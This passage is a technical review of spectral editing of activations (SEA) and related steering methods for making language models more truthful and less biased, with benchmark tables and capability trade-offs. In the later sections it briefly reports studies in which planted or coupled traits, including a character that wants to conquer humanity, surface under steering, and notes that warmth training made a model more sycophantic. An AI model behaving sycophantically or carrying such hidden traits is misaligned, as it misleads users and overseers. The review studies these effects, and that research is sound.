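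However, when Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender in one feature space, other nonlinear classifiers could still detect it. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever space they used. The same could happen with Φ-SEA, because the later layers of a language model apply nonlinear functions that may differ from the one used for the edit.

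## How far the unwanted behaviour falls

Qiu and colleagues posted their first results for SEA in May 2024, from tests on six open models that Meta, Google and Mistral AI had released over the previous year. Truthfulness scores rose slightly on most of them. The linear version barely changed results on the bias test, while the nonlinear version raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

### False answers on TruthfulQA

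Each TruthfulQA question comes with one best answer and several other correct and incorrect ones. The MC1 score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best answer the highest probability. MC2 is the share of probability the model gives to all the correct answers together.

For the main test, Qiu and colleagues fitted the projections on HaluEval and chose the settings by cross-validation on TruthfulQA. (An appendix names BBQ as the source of the answer pairs, which is probably a slip.) These are the results for the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B:

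| Method | How it works | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 36.96 | 54.68 |
| SEA, top 4 layers | 1,000 pairs, K = 99% | 38.31 | 55.27 |
| SEA, top 21 layers | 2,000 pairs, K = 99.8% | 39.41 | 57.15 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights on 2,000 examples | 35.01 | 54.24 |
| ITI | Adds steering vectors to selected attention heads | 37.01 | 54.66 |
| DoLa | Contrasts the predictions of different layers | 32.97 | 60.84 |
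| ICD | Contrasts the model with a copy prompted to hallucinate | 37.87 | 57.77 |

SEA had the highest MC1 score, 39.41. Its gain of 2.45 points is statistically significant at the 5% level, but amounts to only 20 more correct answers out of 817 questions. DoLa and ICD both scored higher on MC2. The version of SEA that scored 39.41 took 21% longer per answer than the unedited model. The paper's introduction pairs that score with a slowdown of 3.67%, but that figure is for the four-layer version.

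The improvement almost disappeared when the model had to write its own answers. Two fine-tuned language models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. With the 21-layer edit, the share of true answers rose from 47.36% to 50.67%, but the share of informative ones fell from 69.40% to 68.05%. The share that were both rose only from 33.29% to 33.66%. The four-layer edit reached 35.25%. LoRA reached about 42.5%, mainly because over 90% of its answers were informative. SEA's rescaling depends on the whole text, which may be part of the reason for its small gain.

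Some individual answers did improve. When asked about the science of bumblebee flight, the unedited model answered that the laws of aerodynamics make it impossible. The edited model answered instead that the wings produce lift by flapping and gliding.

The gains were smaller on the other models. MC1 rose by 0.3 points on LLaMA-2-13B and by 0.1 points, or about one question, on LLaMA-2-70B. MC2 fell by 0.1 on both. On Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, MC1 rose by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 points. Qiu and colleagues give their truthfulness settings only for LLaMA-2-7B, so they may have tuned the edit less thoroughly for the others.

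### Biased answers on BBQ

BBQ has two halves. In one, the text settles which of two people is the right answer. In the other, the text leaves it open and "unknown" is correct. Qiu and colleagues used only the first half, holding out 5,246 questions for testing, so "unknown" was always wrong. Whatever was neither correct nor "unknown" must have named the wrong person, which gives the last two columns here for LLaMA-2-7B:

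| Method | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong person | Correct when naming a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.0% | 19.6% | 37.4% | 53.5% |
| LoRA | 44.7% | 27.0% | 28.3% | 61.3% |
| Linear SEA | 43.8% | 18.5% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| SEA with ELU | 46.6% | 14.3% | 39.1% | 54.3% |
| SEA with tanh | 48.1% | 11.3% | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| SEA with squared-exponential | 56.2% | 8.1% | 35.7% | 61.1% |

When the unedited model named a person, it was right little more than half the time, even though the text contained the answer. Linear SEA barely changed this. Its small gain in accuracy came from answering "unknown" less often, and it named the wrong person slightly more often. The ELU and tanh versions show the same pattern more strongly.

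Only the squared-exponential version clearly reduced bias as well. On questions whose correct answer goes against a stereotype, it gave the stereotypical answer 42.6% of the time, down from 52.0% for the unedited model. The other three versions stayed within a percentage point of the unedited model, and LoRA reached 40.4%. But even for the squared-exponential version, 11.5 of the 13.2 percentage points gained in accuracy correspond to the drop in "unknown" answers.

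That drop could be harmful on the other half of BBQ, where "unknown" is correct, but Qiu and colleagues did not test this. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's rate of "unknown" answers can distort BBQ results. They steered Qwen2.5-7B by subtracting a multiple of each activation's component along one direction, which they found by contrasting stereotypical and other answers. On 1,500 questions with a clear answer, steering switched 20.8% of the model's responses to "unknown". The bias score for questions without a clear answer fell in all 11 BBQ categories, partly because answering "unknown" more often moves that score closer to zero. The score for questions with a clear answer, which ignores "unknown" responses, fell in only 8.

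On Llama-3.2-3B, however, the same kind of steering changed which person the model chose but hardly changed how often it answered. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the answer rate alongside the bias score. They did not test SEA, which shifted LLaMA-2-7B the opposite way, towards fewer "unknown" answers.

Applying the same subtraction to the best nonlinear version for each of the six models gives a mixed picture. The changes are in percentage points:

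| Model | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | +13.2 | −11.5 | −1.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | +7.5 | −5.8 | −1.7 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | +12.2 | −4.1 | −8.1 |
| Gemma 2B | +2.7 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 7B | +3.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

On LLaMA-2-70B and Gemma 7B, most or all of the gain came from the models naming the wrong person less often, so the nonlinear edit can do more than make a model answer "unknown" less often. On Gemma 2B, the edit made wrong choices more common. Mistral 7B already answered 94.6% of the questions correctly, which left little to improve. Linear SEA changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on every model except LLaMA-2-7B.

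### Does linear separability explain the difference?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that linear SEA did little on BBQ because no straight boundary separates the activations of biased and unbiased answers. Their evidence is the t-SNE plot in which the two groups overlap, but t-SNE doesn't preserve straight lines. Training a linear classifier on the activations would be a better test. For hallucination, they cite an earlier classifier that was right 65.1% of the time, but they give no accuracy figure for bias.

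The results fit this explanation only in part, because if nonlinearity were enough, all three nonlinear versions should have reduced stereotyping. On LLaMA-2-7B, the tanh and ELU versions mostly replaced "unknown" answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The squared-exponential version did reduce stereotyping, possibly because it detects patterns that the others miss. But its lossy inverse changes the activations even without any projection, and nobody has reported how that alone affects BBQ scores.

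### What each part of SEA contributes

The projection onto the least-covarying directions is only one part of SEA. To see what each part contributes, Qiu and colleagues removed or changed one at a time and measured the effect on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B:

| Version | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SEA | 39.41 | 57.15 |
| No edit | 36.96 | 54.68 |
| Negative projection only | 34.88 | 52.61 |
| Positive projection only | 26.56 | 53.32 |
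| Roles of good and bad answers reversed | 35.13 | 53.38 |
| Average of the two projections, no rescaling | 35.86 | 54.01 |
| Top 3 layers only | 38.43 | 55.77 |
| Bottom 3 layers only | 36.23 | 54.56 |

With the negative projection alone, the model answered 17 fewer questions truthfully than with no edit, a loss nearly as large as full SEA's gain. This is the most direct evidence on whether removing the directions that co-vary most with bad answers suppresses the behaviour, and it counts against the idea. However, Qiu and colleagues don't mention retuning K or the number of layers, so they probably used the full method's settings. A gentler negative projection might have done better.

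They explain the result as compensation, with each projection making up for information that the other loses. This explains why the sum does better than either projection alone, but not what the lost information is. According to the shared-content explanation, it is mostly the content of the prompt, which the negative projection erases and the positive one restores. The net effect would be a small edit along the directions where good and bad answers differ.

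The reversed edit supports this second account. Before rescaling, it changes each activation by as much as full SEA does, but in the opposite direction. The scores also moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, rising 2.45 points with the normal edit and falling 1.83 with the reversed one. So the benefit seems to come from the difference between the two sets of directions. Both accounts could still be true, since shared content may be what the projections restore for each other.

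Qiu and colleagues do not report how much the positive projection keeps of each direction that the negative projection removes. This would help show how much of the removed material is shared. An average near 100% would mean that the negative projection mostly removes things that good answers need, while an average near zero would mean that the shared-content explanation is wrong. They also do not report the effect of removing the same number of random directions, a test that Belrose and colleagues ran for LEACE.

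Rescaling matters too, though less than either projection. Averaging the two projected vectors instead lowered the score by 3.55 points, more than SEA's advantage over the unedited model. Editing only the top three layers gained 12 of the 20 extra questions, while editing only the bottom three lowered the score slightly. This fits the earlier finding that activations in the top layers of LLaMA-2-7B vary most closely with whether an answer is hallucinated.

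### The threshold and the number of demonstrations

Qiu and colleagues also tried four values of K (95%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.99%) while editing one to five of the top layers. MC1 generally peaked near 99.5%. They suggest that raising K at first captures more of the good behaviour and removes more of the bad, but eventually also captures noise from the positive demonstrations and removes useful information from the negative ones.

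The way SEA merges its projections gives another reason to expect a peak. Before rescaling, the edited activation is z + P⁺z − Rz, where P⁺ projects onto the top positive directions and R onto the top negative ones. All these directions are combinations of the recorded neutral activations. At K = 100%, with 2,000 demonstrations in a 4,096-dimensional model, both sets will normally contain 2,000 directions and span the same space. P⁺ and R are then identical, and the edit does nothing:

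z + P⁺z − Rz = z.

Any benefit must therefore disappear as K approaches 100%. This may not explain the whole decline at 99.99%, because the singular values fall so fast that even this threshold can leave out most of the 2,000 directions. Still, raising K can eventually weaken the full SEA edit, even though it always makes the negative projection alone remove more.

Adding demonstrations generally kept improving results up to 2,000 pairs on TruthfulQA and 1,500 on BBQ. Unlike a prompt, SEA can use more demonstrations than fit in the model's context, because it processes them beforehand.

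### Two behaviours at once, and other tests of bias

Someone who wants a model to be both truthful and unbiased could pool the two sets of demonstrations and compute a single pair of projections. Qiu and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-2-7B:

| Edit | TruthfulQA MC1 | BBQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.96 | 43.02 |
| Linear, one behaviour at a time | 38.31 | 43.80 |
| Linear, both together | 36.84 | 43.17 |
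| Squared-exponential, bias only | – | 56.17 |
| Nonlinear, both together | 37.09 | 54.44 |

They conclude that the joint edit improves both behaviours, but the linear version got one fewer question right on TruthfulQA. The nonlinear version got one more right and kept most of its gain on BBQ. They suspect that the two behaviours need edits that differ in direction and size. Pooling the prompts may also be a problem, because those from HaluEval and BBQ look very different. The directions that separate the two datasets could then rank near the top in both matrices and use up much of the threshold.

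The bias edits partly carried over to other tests. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype. The unedited model gave the stereotypical sentence the higher probability in 64.2% of pairs. This fell to 64.1% with linear SEA fitted on BBQ and to 58.0% with the nonlinear version. It fell from 53.2% to 45.5% for race and colour but rose from 75.8% to 78.0% for age.

Qiu and colleagues treat a lower percentage as less biased, but a model with no preference would score about 50%, so the result for race and colour slightly overshoots. General damage to the model could also push scores towards 50% by making it worse at telling the two sentences apart, but such damage would not easily explain a score below 50%.

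On ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, the linear bias edit raised accuracy from 51.2% to 52.6% and the nonlinear one raised it to 56.4%. The truthfulness edit lowered accuracy to 49.6%. This version of the test is multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure whether the model writes less toxic text.

### Newer comparisons

The most thorough later test of SEA is in *IDEEA*, from September 2026, which compares it with other edits that need no training. The paper's own method, also called IDEEA, chooses a steering vector for each input. For selected attention heads, it groups the activations of good and bad answers into clusters and pairs each bad cluster with a good one, which gives several possible directions. It then adds the direction that best matches the current activation.

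All methods learned their directions from one half of TruthfulQA. For SEA, the researchers tried four values of K and up to nine choices for the number of layers, from one to all of them. They chose the settings on 80% of the evaluation questions, scored the rest, and repeated this five times so that every question was held out once. The models wrote their own answers, and two fine-tuned language models judged them. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. CAA adds one steering vector at a single layer.

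| Model | No edit | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 57.2 |

SEA did best on two of the six models, but on one it did slightly worse than no edit. Its average relative gain was 17.4%, compared with 34.2% for this version of IDEEA and 28.5% for a second version. These averages depend heavily on Gemma 2 2B, where IDEEA doubled a very low score. Without that model, SEA's average gain would be about 21% and IDEEA's about 20%. So SEA is still competitive with newer methods of its kind on truthfulness, but less reliable.

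The jump from 56.7% to 87.3% on Llama 2 7B is much larger than the 0.4 points that Qiu and colleagues found for written answers. The judges and prompts were different, and the directions came from TruthfulQA questions instead of HaluEval. The edit may also have differed, because *IDEEA* describes SEA as replacing the residual stream, whereas the original edits only the MLP's output. Most of the jump came from the share of informative answers, which rose from 63.0% to 89.1%, while the share of true answers rose from 93.7% to 98.2%. Refusals such as "I have no comment" fell from 36.5% to 7.6%, so a large part of SEA's benefit, as on BBQ, came from the model refusing less often.

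SEA did worse on other behaviours in tests on Llama 3 8B. Its success rate at turning the model's left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones was 12.4%, compared with 12.0% for no edit, 45.6% for CAA and 50.6% for IDEEA. In a game about dividing money, SEA strengthened four social traits by 59% on average, the smallest gain of any method. It did better at preventing toxic answers to malicious prompts, raising the share of safe responses from 74.0% to 78.7%. ITI reached 79.1% and the second version of IDEEA reached 84.7%.

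*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) reports an even weaker result. On Gemma 2 9B, SEA scored 79.7 for truthful and informative answers, compared with 79.5 for no edit and 92.2 for the paper's own method. SEA also hardly changed how strongly three models expressed emotions. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the score rose from 16.5 to 17.7 out of 100, while CAA reached 58.6. In 20-turn conversations, at most 2% of replies under SEA expressed the intended concept.

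This was a hard test for SEA because the researchers edited only one layer in the middle or upper part of each model. In *IDEEA*, the best setting for the same Gemma model edited 16 layers. Most of the tasks also required the model to add something to its text, such as surprise or references to fishing, rather than suppress an unwanted behaviour.

*REAL* (2025) tests both the linear and squared-exponential versions of SEA on Llama 3 8B. The model received a text that contradicted what it had learned in training, and the aim was to control which of the two it relied on. On the NQSwap dataset, the unedited model gave the answer from the text 42.7% of the time. Linear SEA raised this to 43.6%, squared-exponential SEA to 57.1% and the paper's own method to 80.2%. When the aim was to answer from memory instead, both versions of SEA lowered the success rate, from 26.6% to 21.0% with the linear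 version and 13.6% with the squared-exponential one, while the paper's own method raised it to 49.3%.

Methods that do some training can improve truthfulness more. In *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train classifiers to detect activations likely to lead to bad answers, and edit only those. They make the smallest linear change that makes the classifier accept the result with a chosen probability, using a measure of size that compares averages and spreads. On the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B, this raised MC1 from 35.4 to 40.0. In the same comparison, LoFiT, which trains a steering vector for each of several attention heads, reached 57.0. SEA had gained 0.3 points on that model, from a different starting score.

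## Effects on general capability, and whether edit size predicts them

To check whether SEA damages other abilities, such as recalling facts or doing arithmetic, Qiu and colleagues ran the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B on six control tasks, with and without SEA. One of these, ToxiGen, is close to the bias edit's target, and the other five test general abilities. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. Natural Questions contains factual questions that people typed into Google, GSM8K and MathQA contain mathematical word problems, and MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects.

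On Natural Questions and GSM8K, the model writes an answer, which counts only if it exactly matches the correct one. On the other three tasks, the model gets credit for giving the right option the highest probability. The scores are percentages:

| Edit | HellaSwag | Natural Questions | GSM8K | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 22.83 | 22.44 | 31.69 | 46.45 |
| Linear, for truthfulness | 57.08 | 22.16 | 22.67 | 31.36 | 46.75 |
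| Linear, for bias | 57.78 | 22.74 | 21.91 | 31.62 | 46.35 |
| Nonlinear, for bias | 51.93 | 14.90 | 20.92 | 30.05 | 45.30 |

Neither linear edit changed any score by more than 0.7 points. The nonlinear edit lowered the HellaSwag score by 5.85 points and the Natural Questions score by 7.92, which meant over a third fewer correct answers on Natural Questions. Qiu and colleagues attribute these drops to the approximate inverse.

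The nonlinear edit's losses on the other three tasks look small partly because the unedited model's scores were not far above chance. MathQA has five options per question, so guessing gives about 20%, and the unedited model scored less than 12 points above that. The edit lowered the MathQA score by 1.64 points, or 14% of this margin. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, it lowered the score by 5.85 points, or 18% of the margin. The two losses are therefore fairly similar as shares of the model's margin above chance.

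### How much could be chance?

The published scores have no error bars, but the number of questions gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 0.5 points on HellaSwag (10,042 questions), 1.1 on GSM8K (1,319 questions), 0.7 on Natural Questions, 0.9 on MathQA and 0.4 on MMLU.

Of the ten scores for the linear edits, only the HellaSwag score after the truthfulness edit differs from the unedited score by more than a standard error, with a drop of 0.70. On GSM8K, the two linear edits changed the number of correct answers by 3 and 7. The nonlinear edit's losses on HellaSwag and Natural Questions are more than ten standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

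However, these standard errors describe how much a score would vary with a different set of questions. Here both versions of the model answered the same questions, which makes small effects easier to detect. If an edit turns b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right, out of n questions, the score changes by (c − b)/n. If both kinds of change are equally likely, the standard error of this difference is about √(b + c)/n.

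The 0.70-point drop on HellaSwag is a net loss of 70 answers. If the edit changed the outcome on 5% of the questions, the standard error would be 0.22 points, and the loss would almost certainly be real. If it changed the outcome on 20%, the standard error would be 0.45 points, and the loss could easily be chance. The scores alone therefore can't show whether the truthfulness edit slightly damaged the model, but counts of the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right would.

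An edit may still be harmful even if its measured effect is within the margin of error. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319 questions, so a true loss of one point would usually go unnoticed.

### Comparing edits at equal suppression

An edit that does nothing passes every control task. The linear bias edit comes close to doing nothing. It raised accuracy on BBQ by only 0.8 points, compared with 13.2 for the nonlinear edit, so it may just be weaker rather than safer.

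To find out, one would run both edits at several strengths, by varying K and the number of layers, and compare them at settings that suppress the behaviour equally. A weaker nonlinear edit might keep much of the gain on BBQ while doing less harm to general capability. It would probably still do some harm, because the approximate inverse would lose information at any value of K.

Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark of other methods, in which Wu and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma 2 models towards named concepts. As the strength increased, every method made the model worse at following instructions. With edits at later layers, the concept appeared more often as strength increased. At earlier layers it became more common and then rarer again, so past a certain point a stronger edit can make both the concept rarer and the model worse at following instructions.

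Wu and colleagues combined fluency, instruction following and the presence of the concept into one score from 0 to 2, using the best strength for each concept. Adding an ordinary steering vector scored 0.24, and prompting the model scored 0.89. A comparison of edits should therefore include a good prompt, because an edit can outperform other edits and still do worse than prompting.

The choice of strength also has to take capability into account. For each behaviour, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selects the setting with the largest gain whose losses on a set of protected benchmarks stay within a fixed limit. It then freezes that setting and tests it on new questions, with no option to choose again if the result is bad. Qiu and colleagues instead chose their truthfulness settings by TruthfulQA score alone. Under that rule, an edit that scores a tenth of a point higher is chosen even if it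 does far more damage elsewhere.

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows, in a study of toxicity, what can go wrong without a capability score. Its method, LinEAS, multiplies each entry of an activation by one number and adds another. It trains these numbers for all the edited layers together, so that the entries take similar values on toxic and non-toxic text throughout the model. The researchers trained it on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, then gave the models 2,546 prompts meant to provoke toxic text and used a classifier to measure the toxicity of the outputs.

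The table shows the percentage of toxic answers and the MMLU score for two models. Lin-AcT makes the same kind of edit as LinEAS but fits each layer separately. The last row shows a fine-tuned model, which had an unfair advantage because its training rewarded passing the same classifier.

| Edit | Qwen 7B: toxic | Qwen 7B: MMLU | DeepSeek 7B: toxic | DeepSeek 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 74.3 | 18.6 | 48.3 |
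| CAA, middle layer | 22.3 | 73.5 | 19.1 | 44.8 |
| CAA, all layers | 9.3 | 48.6 | 0.3 | 23.1 |
| ITI | 20.7 | 74.2 | 15.2 | 48.5 |
| Lin-AcT | 16.0 | 73.6 | 11.1 | 47.7 |
| LinEAS | 15.4 | 73.6 | 12.1 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.6 | 74.1 | 5.1 | 47.8 |

CAA at all layers reduced toxicity the most, almost eliminating toxic answers from DeepSeek 7B, but it also brought the model's MMLU score below the 25% expected from guessing. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next token, rose from 8.5 to more than 1,000. A low toxicity score doesn't rule out this kind of damage because, as Rodríguez and colleagues point out, random sentences are also non-toxic.

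LinEAS and Lin-AcT have the same MMLU score on Qwen 7B, so their toxicity can be compared directly. The difference, 15.4% against 16.0%, is within the variation between repeated runs. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, LinEAS reduced toxic answers from 13.4% to 4.0% and Lin-AcT reduced them to 7.8%, with MMLU scores of 52.2 and 52.4. Training the layers together therefore seems to help on some models. However, the table gives only one strength for each version of a method, and CAA at all layers might have done much better at a lower strength.

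In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the steering methods at different strengths to draw curves of the trade-off with capability. They measured truthfulness by how often Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B gave the true answer to a TruthfulQA question a higher probability than a plausible false one. They measured capability by averaging scores on GSM8K and on tests of programming and commonsense. At equal capability, their method did better than the best steering method by 9.8% on truthfulness, 17.2% on refusing harmful requests and 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning.

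Steer2Edit starts from an ordinary steering vector v but uses it to change the model's weights. For each attention head and each MLP neuron, it computes g, the cosine of the angle between v and that component's average output. It then strengthens or weakens the component's output along v by an amount proportional to

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

ρ limits total editing, and α determines how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, a component with g = 0.3 gets λ = 0.5, one with g = −0.2 gets −0.25, and one with g = 0.05 gets no edit. The method leaves alone components that have little to do with the behaviour, which is probably why it does less damage elsewhere.

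The best settings for truthfulness and safety applied most of the editing to a few attention heads. SEA edits only MLP outputs. If truthfulness in LLaMA-2-7B also depends mainly on attention heads, SEA may have to make larger changes than editing those heads would require.

These curves average over several tasks, which can hide a large loss on one of them. SEA's nonlinear edit lowered the average score on its five control tasks by 3.6 points, but it lowered the Natural Questions score by more than twice as much.

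### Long answers and other behaviours

Damage can also build up as a model writes. Suppose an edit gives each new token a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer. A five-token answer would stay on track 99.5% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer would do so only 37% of the time. A multiple-choice test, where the model compares a few given options, could easily miss this.

SEA's control tasks include few long answers. Answers to Natural Questions are usually a few words, and solutions to GSM8K problems are a few sentences. As evidence of fluency, Qiu and colleagues give two example answers. The gains on TruthfulQA almost disappeared when the model wrote its own answers, and the results on the control tasks could weaken in a similar way.

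An edit can also change behaviours that no capability test measures. Shi and colleagues describe a way to measure this that comes from work on medical recordings of brain activity. In that work, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) gradually strengthened an edit and tracked its effects on the target concept and on concepts that should have stayed the same. They then took the gap between these effects and subtracted the gap that a random edit would produce. Some concepts could be changed selectively, but others could not. No edit suppressed signs of disease without also affecting the patient's apparent age, or the reverse.

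Unwanted side effects can occur in language models even when two behaviours have perpendicular directions. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character loves owls and acacia trees. Another studies quantum mechanics because it wants to conquer humanity, and a third explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the model showed none of the characters' traits when asked relevant questions.

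They then added a steering vector for the first trait only, computed from the model's answers with and without that trait. The second trait also appeared, in up to 60% of answers for the owl lover, 90% for the would-be conqueror and 70% for the duck. The same kind of steering did not produce the second trait in a model that had not been given the documents.

Steering along one trait's vector can also produce a second trait, even after the overlap between their vectors is removed. Hahm and colleagues projected the second trait's direction out of the first trait's vector, and the second trait still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. The link must therefore arise at least partly from how later layers process the edited activation.

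These percentages are the highest from many combinations of layer and strength. The researchers also created the links on purpose, and links that arise in ordinary training may be weaker. But some do exist. Hahm and colleagues cite work in which training a model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic.

This result suggests that removing one behaviour's direction can affect other behaviours even when their directions are perpendicular to it. It also shows that ordinary control tasks aren't enough to find such effects. Training on the documents barely changed the model's scores on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, although it had created a link to wanting to conquer humanity. Testers would have to ask about many other behaviours while the edit is running.

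### Does a larger edit do more harm?

The argument for a minimal edit implies that edits that move activations further should usually do more damage. Qiu and colleagues don't report the size of any edit, so their results can't test this. The number of edited layers is no substitute for edit size. The truthfulness edit changed 21 layers and did little measurable harm, while the squared-exponential and tanh bias edits changed only 2.

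Some evidence supports a link between an edit's size and the harm it does. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Engels and colleagues (2025) with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Engels and colleagues split the approximation error into the part that a linear formula could predict from the activation and the rest. For each part, replacing activations with versions that contained that error raised the model's loss in proportion to the error's length.

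SEA's edits differ in kind, and a smaller edit could do more damage than a larger one for several reasons.

In GPT-2 Small, the later layers are about ten million times more sensitive to some directions than to others. A single direction can also have a large effect in a larger model. Shi and colleagues report a test by Anthropic in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding a harmful intention to the questions reduced its accuracy to 48.1%, and steering against one refusal feature raised it to 93%.

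A few very large values can also dominate the average. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream, because a few entries take huge values at particular tokens. A sparse autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that one direction.

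Edit size could be misleading in the same way. In GPT-2, the dominant direction holds 97% of the variance, so an edit that erased every other direction would remove only 3% of the variance, even though it would destroy almost everything the layer had computed about the text.

The problem may be smaller for SEA, because it edits MLP outputs in the upper layers instead of the residual stream, and Delisle and Tan say that early MLPs produce the huge values. Reporting the edit size with and without the dominant direction would settle the question. Leaving out the first token isn't a reliable fix, because it cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen2.5 7B.

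Edits at several layers can also add up to more than their separate sizes suggest. If 21 layers each move the residual stream by a distance of 1, the total squared distance is 21 when the moves are all perpendicular to each other, and 21², or 441, when they are all in the same direction. This calculation ignores how each layer responds to earlier edits, which could make the total larger or smaller.

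With CAA on Qwen 7B, editing the middle layer lowered the MMLU score by less than 1 point, while editing all 28 layers lowered it by 26. Part of the reason may be double counting, because the difference between toxic and non-toxic text in the residual stream at one layer already includes the differences that earlier layers added. If each layer adds one unit, the difference at layer 10 is 10 units, and adding the full difference at every layer gives 1 + 2 + … + 28 = 406 units instead of 28. SEA avoids this problem because it edits each MLP's own contribution, but it still doesn't account for how earlier edits change the input to later layers.

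An average edit size also depends on the texts used to compute it. The choice of texts also matters for a different kind of edit, which inserts new facts into a model's weights. These methods protect the directions that are active on a reference collection of texts, usually Wikipedia. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced Wikipedia with text written by the model itself, starting each passage from a random token. After 20,000 edits, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K with this reference and 10.9% with Wikipedia.

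In a smaller test, they made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public:

| Reference texts | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77.6% | 52.7% | 35.2% |
| Sample of the model's own training data | 77.4% | 55.2% | 48.5% |

One version is much worse at mathematics than the other, but their HellaSwag scores do not show this. A control task that resembles the protected texts can therefore miss serious damage.

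The same could happen with SEA, whose demonstrations are questions with short answers. Suppose a removed direction has a variance of 0.1 across the demonstrations and 10 across code. The edit would be small on the demonstrations but a hundred times as large on code. LEACE could do even worse on unfamiliar text, because its edits, unlike those of an orthogonal projection, can be longer than the activation.

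Where an activation ends up may matter more than how far it moves. Shi and colleagues describe work by Cassano and colleagues (2026), who erased concepts from image generators by giving autoencoder features a negative strength. Depending on the autoencoder, 44.7% to 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range. Between 43% and 61% of the images had visible faults, compared with 1% or 2% for the unedited generators. Weaker edits left some of the unwanted concept in place.

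Cassano and colleagues then used the features only to find the affected parts of an image, and replaced the activations there. For one method, this reduced the share of faulty images from 57% to 16.3%. Their explanation is that the original edits had pushed the activations outside the range the model was trained on. SEA's rescaling keeps each coordinate at its original overall size, but the combination of coordinates may still be one the model would not normally produce.

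### A random edit of the same size

Researchers often test whether the choice of directions matters by comparing an edit with the removal of random directions. They usually match the number of directions, which makes the control much too weak. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, 30 random directions account on average for 30/4,096, or 0.7%, of the variance. In the earlier made-up example, the 30 directions that SEA would remove accounted for 96%, about 130 times as much. Removing only 0.7% of the variance would probably be harmless whether or not SEA had chosen its directions well. The same caution applies to the part-of-speech test of LEACE, in which removing random subspaces barely raised the loss.

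Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, ran a comparison of this kind on models that describe images. For each attention head in the middle layers, they took the matrix that determines how strongly tokens attend to each other, computed its SVD, and weakened the top few directions. The control weakened the same number of random directions. Lower hallucination scores are better in this table, and MMMU is a test of college-level questions with images:

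| Model and edit | Hallucination score | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 31.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 3 random directions | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, top 3 directions | 28.6 | 50.8 |
| Pixtral-12B, none | 34.1 | 45.4 |
| Pixtral-12B, 3 random directions | 34.0 | 45.7 |
| Pixtral-12B, top 3 directions | 33.8 | 43.1 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that hallucination is specific to the top directions, but their random control edit was probably several times smaller than the edit it was meant to match. In a head with 128 directions, three random ones hold on average 2.3% of the total squared strength. The top three could hold 10% in one head and 36% in another, the figures Tiwari and colleagues use to explain their measure. The random edit also changed the MMMU scores less, as one would expect from a smaller edit.

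Studies that remove autoencoder features have the same problem. Shi and colleagues describe one in which Marks and colleagues (2025) wanted a classifier to recognise professions without relying on gender. Removing 55 features that a person had judged irrelevant to professions raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random features left it at 24.4%. If most features are rarely active, the random removal may hardly have changed the activations.

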